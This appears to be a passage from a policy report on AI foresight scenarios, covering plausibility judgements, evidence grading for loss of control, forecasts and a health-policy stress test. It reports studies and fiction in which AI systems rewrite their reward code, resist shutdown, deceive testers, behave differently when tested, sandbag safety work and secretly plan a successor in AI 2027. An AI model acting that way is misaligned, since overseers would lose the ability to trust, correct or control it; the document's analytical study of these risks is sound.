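There is also evidence that people resist AI advice. The Government Office for Science cites a study in which 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when they had rated the AI's advice more highly. This may not contradict Take-Off, because people in that study had the option of the expert. In everyday life the expert may charge by the hour or have a six-week waiting list, so people often have to choose between a chatbot and nobody. Scenario writers asking how far people will rely on AI for advice should therefore also decide how available doctors,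 lawyers and patient friends will be.

Among companion users, 35% say their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. If a man asks whether his sister was unreasonable and the chatbot agrees that she was, he appears to have a second opinion but is deferring to his own. The danger in Take-Off is different, because the leading system has its own aims and could use people's trust to pursue them. Scenario writers would do well to treat the two dangers separately, since a less flattering chatbot would help with the first but could make the second worse if people trusted it more.

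### Believing that AI is conscious

The Centre for Future Generations considered using perceived consciousness as a parameter, with a threshold of at least half of the US population perceiving AI systems as conscious. It then dropped the parameter as "upstream", like public backlash, because it expected the main effect to be on an international safety agreement. Basing the parameter on what people believe is sensible, since beliefs can change politics whether or not they are true.

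The Centre's reason for dropping it is less convincing. People who think a system is conscious may object to retraining it or switching it off, which directly affects control. In Take-Off, campaigners for AI rights could end up defending a misaligned system without knowing its aims, although the British paper does not make this connection. A determined group much smaller than half the population could delay a shutdown in court. If a system really were conscious, though, the campaigners might have a valid objection, and a scenario that treated them only as an obstacle would hide a moral question that officials would have to face.

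Surveys of companion users offer only indirect evidence. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 36% of companion users, or about 10% of all adult internet users, agreed that AI cares about their well-being. Some may mean only that it sounds caring. One respondent was sure that AI does not care but said "it is good at making me feel like it does".

A government could poll people directly to see whether the Centre's threshold is approaching. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed both AI researchers and the public about their beliefs. Another survey series on AI, morality and sentience has editions from 2021 and 2023.

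### Who gets to ask the questions

Officials and invited experts chose the British uncertainties. Two other approaches bring in a wider range of people, in very different ways.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center collects experts' predictions without merging them into a few consistent stories. For *Being Human in 2035* (2025), it asked how living with AI would change twelve human capacities, such as empathy, curiosity and the ability to act independently. In *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025), most of the 301 experts who answered expected mostly negative change in nine of the twelve. The polling firm SSRS (2025) then surveyed 1,005 American adults for the centre and found them more negative than positive about all twelve. Of these adults, 53% expected mostly negative change in the capacity to think deeply about complex concepts, and 14% expected mostly positive change (Imagining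 the Digital Future Center, 2025).

In the centre's comparison of the two groups (2025), the public was more pessimistic than the experts about curiosity, creative thinking, decision-making and people's ability to reflect on their own thinking. The experts worried somewhat more about trust in shared values. These answers are expectations, not evidence of AI's effects, but they help scenario writers see which losses the public fears and a panel of experts might rate as minor. However, both groups had to work from the centre's list of twelve, and only the experts could add to it in essays.

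*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) draws on responses from 386 of the more than 4,000 experts invited to write about how people would cope with a much larger role for AI. Of those 386, 251 gave written answers. Because fewer than one in ten of those invited responded, the percentages should not be taken as the view of experts in general. About a quarter of the essay writers who answered a question about language models said they had used one at least somewhat in writing, even though the project was about human independence.

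Some of the essays raise questions that the British scenarios do not. Paul Saffo predicts that people will lose solitude because the company of AI will be so tempting that they never choose to be alone, a change that would look like a success in a survey of loneliness. Greg Sherwin expects some people to form "analog communities" with deliberately "dumb" homes. The British stories contain protesters and populist parties but hardly anyone who quietly lives without AI, so a ministry could not use them to check whether such people could still see a doctor or pay a tax bill. In an earlier Imagining the Digital Future Center collection, Toby Shulruff asks who will bear the hidden burdens of AI, from mining minerals to labelling data, and expects them to fall mainly on poorer communities.

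Media Evolution, the Swedish non-profit, has people build the futures together. Its *Collaborative Foresight* says a typical cycle lasts four months and has 15 to 20 core contributors, who each give four full days, and public workshops for anyone else. The autumn 2026 cycle, *Futures of Human Collaboration and AI*, is about how AI might shape the way people work together in 2036. The organisers are looking for participants from factories as well as offices. They ask what happens between colleagues when AI becomes part of their work, and deliberately set aside the relationship between a person and an AI system.

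That question is largely missing from the British scenarios, where AI replaces workers, helps them or weakens their skills. A junior employee who takes every question to a chatbot may learn just as much as before but never get to know the older colleague at the next desk. The organisers also scheduled an open session for outsiders to criticise the draft scenarios while there was still time to change them, nine days before the core group's last workshop.

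The method has weaknesses of its own. A nurse on shifts or a parent without childcare will struggle to attend three full Fridays in Malmö. The organisers also don't test the stories against evidence. In Media Evolution's *Enhancing Human Capabilities and Creativity* (2022), for example, AI governs society by the 2080s and people do their productive work by dreaming. A copywriter expanded what the group had devised, so readers can't tell which ideas came from the participants.

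The questions that follow these stories are the best part of them. In one future, AI has replaced organisations and assigns everyone's work, and the question is whether people would organise anyway. In another, people live entirely within their local communities, and Media Evolution asks whether this is "chosen or forced". The same question would improve both British stories about AI companions. One person in Rainie and Husser's survey lives in isolation because of poor health and relies on AI for social needs. Policies to discourage AI companions would deprive that person of company unless someone also arranged visits.

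## Judging whether a scenario is plausible

Scenario writers almost always call their stories plausible, and readers have to decide whether they agree. This is hard partly because scholars define plausibility in several ways, and partly because the details that make a story convincing usually make it less likely.

### What plausibility means

*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, 2013) defines a scenario as plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable", or able to happen. It distinguishes plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability. A story in which every country scraps its AI chips within a week is consistent, because no part of it contradicts another, but it isn't plausible. The paper proposes a set of signs of plausibility and illustrates them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona.

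This definition lets people argue about evidence instead of comparing gut feelings. However, somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and there is never much evidence for an event that would be the first of its kind.

In *Understanding “plausibility”*, Urueña (2019) distinguishes between using plausibility to filter out scenarios and using it to get people to think further about the future. Suppose a minister finds it implausible that a hospital could be unable to switch off its AI system. An engineer then explains that nobody left on the staff can run the wards without it. The minister now finds the same scenario plausible and has learned something about the hospital. A team that used plausibility only as a filter might have dropped the scenario before that conversation.

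Plausibility therefore depends on the reader as well as the story. CFG acknowledges that such judgements vary from person to person, and *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (Schmidt-Scheele, 2020) adds that they also vary with the method behind a scenario.

A team can use both plausibility and probability to judge a scenario, although scenario planners have often treated them as competing alternatives. In a 2022 review, Glette-Iversen and colleagues described plausibility as combining likelihood with a judgement about the knowledge behind it. For example, two analysts might each give an event a 5% chance, one after studying fifty years of power cuts and the other after thinking about a kind of AI that nobody has built. New information could easily move the second estimate to 1% or 30%.

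### Plausible futures and surprising ones

In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues object that requiring scenarios to be plausible screens out surprises. People judge a story by comparing it with what they already know, so when they are asked for plausible futures, they imagine ones that resemble the past.

An experiment tested this with 264 people who had university degrees. Participants studied diagrams of the forces behind COVID-19 deaths in England and British house prices, saw a recent figure for each, and gave a high and a low estimate for a date in 2022. Depending on their group, they were asked for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values. The table shows the average gap between the high and low estimates, combining the simple and complex versions of the diagrams.

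| Word in the instructions | House price | Deaths in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £76,000 | 5,100 |
| Plausible | £91,000 | 7,400 |
| Surprising | £193,000 | 25,000 |

Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people understand "plausible" in much the same way as "probable", so the word does little to broaden their thinking. Their evidence is somewhat weaker than this conclusion suggests. For house prices, they found a small difference between "plausible" and "probable". For deaths, a few very large answers raised the average for "surprising", and the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold in a two-sided test. The participants also worked alone online for about 20 minutes, whereas a real scenario team may talk for days.

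A wider range isn't necessarily better, since people can be both extreme and wrong. Still, it takes very little effort to ask workshop participants what would surprise them and then check whether any of their answers is worth developing into a scenario.

A reader can turn these ideas into questions. Here they are for the British scenario Take-Off, in which a leading AI system hides its aims:

| Question | Answer for Take-Off |
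|---|---|
| What evidence is there that each step could happen? | Some laboratory evidence of deception, but no case of an AI system secretly working against a country that depends on it |
| Does each step follow from the one before? | Mostly: the race explains why governments cut testing short and hand over critical systems |
| Who finds it plausible, and what do they know? | An AI researcher can judge the hidden aims, but a grid engineer can better judge the handover |
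| How good is the knowledge behind any estimate? | Fairly good for the recent pace of progress, poor for how a system would behave once it could resist people |
| What surprising future does the set leave out? | Very capable AI that people refuse to use |

### How detail misleads

Suppose a story about losing control has five steps. AI systems become better than people at AI research, one of them acquires aims its developers did not intend, tests miss this, a government puts the system in charge of the power grid, and nobody can switch it off in time. A reader gives each step a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole story is

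0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

A scenario can be unlikely as a whole even if each step is more likely than not, because all of them have to happen. How likely each step is also depends on the steps before it. A government may be very unlikely to hand its power grid to an AI system today, but quite likely to do so in a world where AI already outperforms its engineers. Someone who judges every step by present conditions will therefore estimate a probability for the whole scenario that is much too low.

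The same arithmetic can make almost any scenario look improbable. Splitting each of the five steps in two and giving all ten a 70% chance lowers the total to about 3%, although the story is the same. To keep the total at 17%, each of the ten smaller steps would need a chance of about 84%.

The chance of one story is also a poor guide to the chance of the general outcome, because there may be other ways to reach it. People might lose control through hidden aims, rogue open models or gradual delegation. If each route has a 10% chance and the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

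1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 27%

The routes are probably not independent, since a fierce race between companies could make all three more likely. The chance of at least one happening would be only 10% if they always happened together, and 30% if no two could happen together. So finding Take-Off far-fetched is not enough reason to dismiss loss of control, which could still happen by the other two routes.

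People tend to judge a scenario as more likely when it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

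Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Adding the invasion makes the story less likely, but it gives people a reason for the break in relations, and they seem to judge how coherent the story is instead of how likely it is. This is a problem for scenario writers because much of their job is to supply such reasons. Many people at the congress had used scenarios in their own work, so experience does not seem to protect much against the fallacy.

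Just imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People tended to think the result they had imagined was more likely. Participants in a workshop that spends a whole day on one scenario do much the same thing for longer.

Splitting an outcome into its parts also raises estimates of its probability. In a study Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, students estimated on average a 58% chance that a given death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. The increase is sometimes justified, because a list can remind people of causes they had forgotten. An official who hears "loss of control"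 and thinks only of killer robots may be right to raise their estimate after reading about gradual delegation.

There is less evidence on stories about AI itself. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This counts against the concern, raised by critics of AI takeover scenarios, that dramatic stories distract the public from present harms. But the experiments used headlines, which are much shorter than scenarios, and measured worry rather than judgements of probability, so they do not show how much a story like Take-Off would change an official's estimate.

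A facilitator can reduce these effects by asking participants how likely the general outcome is before they read the story, and by giving them a second, equally detailed story with a different outcome.

### Grading the evidence for loss of control

The first question in the table, about evidence, is the one that Uuk and colleagues tried to answer for loss of control. Their verdicts grade the evidence and are not probabilities. From earlier writing on how AI could escape control, they took eight properties that might enable a system to do so. They then examined 19 studies of these properties and asked about three kinds of validity:

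- Construct validity is about whether a study measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a model that seems to recognise a test may only remember the questions from its training data.
- Content validity is about whether the study covers the whole property. A model that can do each part of copying itself to another computer may still fail to do them all in a row.
- External validity is about whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

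Three of the researchers scored every study on each kind of validity as reasonable, insufficient or in between ("proceed with caution"), and the majority decided. A single score of "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, if at least two scores were "reasonable", the property counted as highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on the study's result. If fewer than two were, it counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments.

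The researchers then combined the ratings for each property into a verdict. For example, situational awareness had a rating of highly implausible from one study and weakly plausible from two others, so they judged it only weakly implausible overall.

| Property | For | Against | Verdict | Verdict with stricter and more generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: pursuing goals without supervision | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
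| Autonomous replication: making and running copies of itself | 1 | 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learning an aim that fits training but fails later | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion: changing people's minds | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how training scores it | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
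| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception: misleading people to reach a goal | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

The same verdict can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Goal misgeneralisation was rated weakly plausible on the basis of one study, and the models in that study may simply have behaved inconsistently. Strategic deception received the same rating after seven assessments, and it is the only property that stays at least weakly plausible under strict scoring.

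The individual experiments show why the scores were cautious. In one study of reward hacking, researchers trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to cheat in. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate it. In a study of self-preservation, researchers put 16 models in crises where a harmful act was the only way to protect their goals. A model that chose the harmful act may have wanted to survive in some sense, or it may just have found the only solution the scenario allowed.

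No study scored "reasonable" for external validity. Uuk and colleagues note that, for the most dangerous abilities, responsible researchers may never be able to do better, because they can't release a self-copying system to see how far it spreads. This is a serious problem for any definition of plausibility that relies on evidence, because the worst futures might not count as more than weakly plausible until they were already happening.

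The scoring involved a lot of judgement. The three raters all agreed on 60% of the 75 scores. But 79% of all their ratings were "proceed with caution", and raters who chose at random in the same proportions would all agree about 49% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.24. Uuk and colleagues argue that kappa is misleadingly low when most ratings fall into one category, and that another measure gives 0.67. The raters seriously disagreed in only two cases, where one chose "reasonable" and another "insufficient".

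All three raters are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. Both facts would tend to bias the raters towards finding danger, yet they still found the evidence weak.

Uuk and colleagues also summarize loss of control as a whole as "weakly plausible", but they did not calculate this by combining the eight properties, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together. Someone reading a scenario will learn more by looking up the properties it depends on. Take-Off depends heavily on strategic deception, which has the broadest evidence. In Open Frontier, rogue systems also have to copy themselves, and the two studies of self-copying have conflicting results. Transformation Economy depends on people gradually handing over decisions. Uuk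 and colleagues left out such passive loss of control, so their verdict is not evidence for or against that scenario.

### Evidence that goes out of date

Uuk and colleagues published their assessment in October 2026, but they searched for studies only up to August 2025 and covered systems released up to the middle of that year. Developers have released several generations of models since then. The assessment is best read as a baseline for mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues warn against treating it as an upper limit on the risk.

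The verdict on situational awareness is probably the most outdated. It was already the least stable, because it is the only one that reverses depending on whether scoring is strict or generous. It depends largely on one well-designed study in which models failed tests of awareness. Negative results lose their value faster than positive ones, because models may well have gained abilities they lacked in early 2025, while a model that could deceive people then has already shown that deception is possible.

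Newer evidence points the other way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This ability is the part of situational awareness that matters most for testing, though the term also covers a model's knowledge of its own workings.

It may not matter how a model recognises a test, since a model that behaves well only because it remembers the questions has still misled its testers. Uuk and colleagues gave a low score to one study of test awareness because the models could have memorised public test questions. That objection is fair if the aim is to find out whether a model understands its situation.

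Test awareness also makes the other seven verdicts less certain. A model that suspects a test might hide a dangerous ability, so studies that found no deception are less reassuring. It might also treat an artificial crisis as fiction and play the villain, so some alarming results could be exaggerated. Researchers therefore need to make tests realistic and watch how AI systems behave after release.

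### How the OECD used expert judgement

The OECD faced a broader question than Uuk and colleagues did, because it wanted to know how capable AI could become by 2030. For their February 2026 paper, Hobbs and colleagues combined published research, trends in test results and interviews with nine experts. Eight of the experts worked at universities, among them Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and one at Britain's AI Security Institute. A larger OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios. The result was four trajectories:

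| Trajectory | AI systems in 2030 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that would take a person hours, but remain unreliable | Give detailed instructions, supply context and check results |
| Progress slows | Do clearly defined tasks that would take hours or days | Define the tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on a computer that would take a month | Set the general direction and limits |
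| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though robots mostly lag behind | Collaborate where necessary |

Hobbs and colleagues set out evidence for and against each one. For acceleration, they point out that AI already helps produce the data that trains new models, and might help discover better methods. Against it, they cite possible shortages of energy and computing power, and a randomised trial in which AI assistants did not make expert programmers more productive in their own field. Other studies found gains, and the assistants in that trial were much weaker than today's.

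The experts answered eight questions, including what they expected the best systems to be able to do in 2030 and what evidence supported their view. They were not asked for probabilities. Their expectations matched the two middle trajectories, but each considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought AI could far surpass people by 2030, while others doubted it would match people even within decades. They had low confidence in their predictions, especially about when specific abilities would arrive.

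The experts did broadly agree that AI would improve quickly at mathematics, programming and other well-defined tasks, and that robots and open-ended tasks would probably take longer. They disagreed more about whether AI would learn to plan over long periods in complicated surroundings. A scenario writer can treat the points of agreement as fairly settled and build different stories around how well AI learns to plan.

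Nine people are too few to represent a field, and none of them worked for a leading AI company. Their views also overlap with the *International AI Safety Report*, but this agreement is not independent confirmation. Bengio chairs the report, its writing team advised Hobbs and colleagues, and the OECD notes that the paper contributed to the report's 2026 edition.

These trajectories are also dated. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, when the length of software tasks that AI could complete in half of attempts was doubling about every seven months. According to the Government Office for Science, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This is a doubling about every three months. AI has already passed its October 2025 level, so a permanent halt there is no longer plausible, but progress could still stall at a higher level.

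### Should scenarios come with likelihoods?

The OECD, the British government and CFG all chose not to assign probabilities to their scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues, writing for the OECD, thought too much was uncertain. The British team put likelihoods outside the scope of its report, which treats the future of AI as deeply uncertain. CFG considered including probabilities but left them out because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and look at the decisions that could lead to it.

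CFG's reason is the most persuasive of the three. Busy people may stop reading a scenario once it is labelled 3% likely, which would defeat its purpose of making them think about something they would otherwise ignore. A number can also look more precise than the knowledge behind it.

Forecasters object that readers assign probabilities to a scenario even when it gives none. Two officials who read Take-Off may disagree about how much to spend on emergency plans. If one privately gives the scenario a 1% chance and the other 40%, they will argue about the budget without noticing that they disagree about how likely the scenario is. Writing the probabilities down would at least let them discuss that disagreement first.

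Scenario teams also make rough judgements of likelihood. When they remove a combination as implausible, they often mean that it is too unlikely to deserve a story. Hobbs and colleagues report that the experts expected the middle two trajectories. Readers will reasonably infer that stalling and acceleration are less likely, but they can't tell whether "less likely" means 5% or 40%.

*Preparing for the Age of AI*, published by the European appliedAI Institute in August 2026, does give probabilities for the next 36 months: 5% for a plateau in AI capabilities, 50% for continued progress at the recent pace, and 45% for accelerated progress. These figures can add up to 100% because the three futures differ only in how fast AI improves and are meant to exclude one another. The institute describes them as projections of one important factor, not full scenarios, which fits the idea of giving probabilities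 to the parts of a scenario instead of the whole.

The institute monitors four technical factors, such as how reliably AI agents work, and combines its findings into the percentages. AI writes the first readings, and human experts supervise them. Some mistakes have got through. For example, the institute puts the 2026 investment of the largest American data-centre companies at more than $600 billion in one place and at $350 billion or more in another. The boundaries between the futures are also loose. On one programming test, continued progress means scores approaching 90% and accelerated progress means scores above 95%, so it is unclear where a score of 93% belongs. The percentages are therefore too imprecise for the difference between 45% and 50% to mean much.

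The figures are still useful because they show where a precise probability matters. The institute proposes 33 measures for Europe. It considers 20 of them worth taking in all three futures, so their value does not depend on the percentages. Another eight are for the two faster futures, which together have a 95% chance. Only five, such as emergency sources of tax revenue, are for accelerated progress alone. Officials could start on most of the measures without first agreeing on how fast AI will advance.

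Forecasters can also estimate the individual steps of a scenario. METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to question eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Among other things, they estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Both CFG's and the British take-off scenarios depend on a step like this. Eighteen people are too few for a precise answer, but they can help show where experts disagree most, which METR also wanted to find out.

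If a measure helps in only one future, an official can calculate how likely that future must be for the measure to be worth its cost. Suppose a backup control room for the power grid costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage if operators lost control of an AI system. The control room is worth building if the chance of losing control is above 10/200, or 5%. Colleagues who would never agree on an exact probability may well agree on whether it is above or below 5%.

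This test works less well for the most extreme scenarios. Human extinction would be so damaging that any measure that might prevent it passes at almost any probability. Since every rival measure passes too, officials have to compare them and ask which would reduce the danger most for the same money.

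## How present choices and new events change what is plausible

The plausibility of a scenario depends partly on what its readers do. An official who reads it and builds a backup control room, for example, makes the worst outcome less likely. Plausibility also depends on what the characters decide, such as whether to switch off a suspicious AI system, and on what the authors decide, such as whether their own government acts at all in the story. These two kinds of decision are easy to confuse, and readers may mistake the result of the authors' choices for a finding about AI.

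### A vote that divides two futures

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its AI research. By September 2027, its newest system, Agent-4, outperforms human researchers and is misaligned. An older system that monitors Agent-4 finds that it does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its internal computations, as if it had been doing the work badly on purpose.

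The scenario branches in October 2027, after a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the press. A committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 secretly designs a successor to protect its own interests. Politicians and generals come to rely on the successor's advice. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027, two months after the vote, was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

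Two of the ten members could have reversed the result by changing their votes, but earlier decisions had made it hard to vote to stop. Agent-4 already ran much of the company's daily business, including its cybersecurity, and it was too late for anything but a last-minute treaty with China. A government that takes the story seriously should therefore act well before any such vote, for instance by requiring companies to be able to fall back on an older system.

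Governments have less influence over some other branch points. CFG's Plateau scenario splits into two endings when a company finishes an enormous training run in mid-2027. In one ending, the new system is barely better and investors pull out. In the other, the run succeeds, and criminals later get hold of a rival's open version. No character chooses which result occurs, so a government can only prepare for both.

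The two endings of *AI 2027* also don't carry equal weight as predictions. The writers reached the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular result. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit research group behind the story, says this was harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The group does not recommend the slowdown ending. It shows one way things could go well, but it isn't evidence that a pause in October 2027 would probably work.

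### How the dated predictions have held up

Unlike the British scenarios, *AI 2027* aims for accuracy and makes many dated predictions, so it is partly a forecast that people can score. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The title of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has caused some confusion. A note added to the web version in November 2025 explains that the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI when the story came out, but that their median dates were somewhat later. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 and 2029 15% each, and later years the remaining 50% has 2027 as the most likely year but the end of 2029 as the median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of the authors says the story's timing roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but was already faster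 than they expected by publication.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the scenario's predictions for 2025. The last row of this table comes from a further check in August.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on a test of software engineering by mid-2025 | 74.5%, up from 72% |
| The leading company earns revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
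| A leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months between the top American companies |
| China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The group concluded that progress on the numerical predictions was at about 65% of the story's pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. The story covers about 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 51 months and end in mid-2029.

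That percentage depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, and the group averaged by category so that these would not dominate. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, but it had also dropped some older predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025 that had fallen short. Some of the increase may come from this change in method.

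The authors were also assessing their own work, though some support has come from a forecaster who had doubted the scenario. He and his colleagues at FutureSearch studied the group's models in 2025, expected slower progress and found the scenario far-fetched. A year later, he wrote that many specific predictions had come close to reality, and began revising his own forecasts.

This is a good record, but it covers only the part of the story before the branch point. The authors thought their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and that the progress they described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. A correct prediction about revenue is little evidence that an AI system will deceive its makers or that a committee will allow it to.

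The AI Futures Project has also kept changing its dates. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding, the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. A ministry should not tie a budget to a date that can move by more than a year in a single quarter, but it can watch for the events that come first in the story.

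### Starting from a future people want

In AI Pathways, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation, chose two futures that it thought people might want and asked what it would take to reach them. In the Tool AI pathway, people get many of the benefits of advanced AI from powerful systems that assist them but have little ability to act alone. In the d/acc pathway, many separate groups develop technology, with a strong emphasis on defence and resilience. The institute says it is not prescribing a single preferred outcome, and it describes tensions and trade-offs as well as benefits. It also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to write questions about milestones in each future, so readers can judge whether the world is moving towards either one.

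Nearly all the experts interviewed for the Tool AI pathway preferred it, at least for the near term, but in a discussion of the project, a team member said people mostly saw it as an interim solution that would give society time to prepare for more autonomous AI.

This approach makes it easier to notice good options that a story about danger leaves out, but it can also lead people to overlook an unlikely step on the way to a desirable end point. In the Tool AI pathway, companies have to limit the autonomy of their systems even though customers will pay for more. The Government Office for Science found in June 2026 that AI systems already operated with high autonomy, which makes this step harder. People would now have to take back autonomy they had given, and many businesses would object.

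The AI Futures Project has since also described a future it wants. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo describes the plan as a proposal, not a prediction, and discusses how the United States and China could agree to slow down. Although the year in the group's titles changed from 2027 to 2040, its forecasts became slightly earlier the month after the plan was published.

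### A government that does nothing

Every story in both British sets is "policy-off", meaning the UK government takes no new action. For example, officials might want to know whether hospitals need a legal duty to keep working when their AI fails. If the story already included that duty, they could not see what difference it made.

Because the stories leave out government action, none of them describes what its authors expect. In the 2023 edition, GO-Science calls it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. It also deliberately left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts it consulted thought that good outcomes would require government action. A reader who takes the five stories as a sample of likely futures will therefore be too pessimistic. The 2026 edition is more balanced, but it still leaves out government action.

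Even a test that follows the rule correctly can mislead. If ten departments each add their own policy to a world in which the other nine do nothing, each policy may look more necessary than it is, because another might prevent the same harm. Separate tests also won't show whether two policies compete for the same engineers. Departments should therefore test their plans together at least once.

One of the 2026 stories, Augmented Growth, also seems to break the rule that British ministers have done nothing new. In it, allies including the "Five Eyes" nations have set shared safety standards for the most capable AI. The report's glossary lists the UK as a member of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance, so British ministers have apparently helped to agree those standards. An official who used the scenario to test the value of such standards would count them twice, because the scenario already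 includes them.

### When the only powerful AI is out of control

Choosing which scenarios to keep can suggest a link between high capability and loss of control that nobody has established. In 2023, two scenarios had the highest possible score for capability. One scored 1 for safety, but the other, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, scored 4. The 2026 set has only one scenario with top capability, Take-Off, in which people have lost control.

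When the Government Office for Science merged the two older stories into Take-Off, it cut the safety score to reflect the new story's themes. One argument for the change is that safety measures tend to lag behind capabilities. The earlier story was also less reassuring than its score, because one system in it might have become too general for anyone to evaluate in every use. But safety measures don't always lag, and someone who reads only the 2026 set could easily conclude that very capable AI always escapes control, because the office chose not to write a story in which it stays under control.

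The gap matters for policy because powerful AI that stays under control would bring its own problems. For example, one company or government might use it to dominate everyone else. A department can fill the gap by raising Take-Off's security score to 4 and asking what would have had to happen by 2028 to make that score believable.

### Testing a health policy

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. Its case study of the Department of Health and Social Care mainly shows one of them, stress-testing, which checks how a plan performs in each scenario.

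The department first restated the uncertainties in its own terms. On security, it asked whether rules could manage risk without making the UK less competitive. On adoption, it asked in part whether the health service would build up British skills or lock itself into one company's platform. It then extended its three chosen scenarios further into the future, to put the system under more extreme but still plausible conditions.

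It compared the three scenarios under the same eight headings. Three were strategic (readiness, value and sovereignty, and competitive position), and the other five were the health system, the care system, patients' experience, the workforce and equity. Finally, staff interviewed people such as clinicians, regulators and academics about whether the stories were credible and complete, coded the anonymous transcripts by theme, and revised the stories.

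The case study includes no findings, so this section uses an invented policy to show how the next steps work. In this example, the department wants AI to read routine scans in every hospital by 2030, with radiologists checking only a sample.

| Scenario | What happens to the plan | What to change now |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented Growth | AI reads scans well, but radiologists get out of practice | Schedule regular sessions without AI |
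| Transformation Economy | The plan works, but two American companies control the best systems | Write exit terms into contracts |
| Take-Off | Radiologists approve results they can no longer check | Keep a separate way of reading urgent scans |
| Slow Burn | Public opposition stops many hospitals from using the system | Do not cut radiologist training in advance |

The department dropped Slow Burn from its own exercise, but here it includes a failure that is missing from the other three scenarios. If the department trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to replace them, patients would wait longer for results. Keeping enough radiologists who can work without AI helps in all four scenarios. It also reduces the savings that made the plan attractive, and ministers should know that before they approve the plan.

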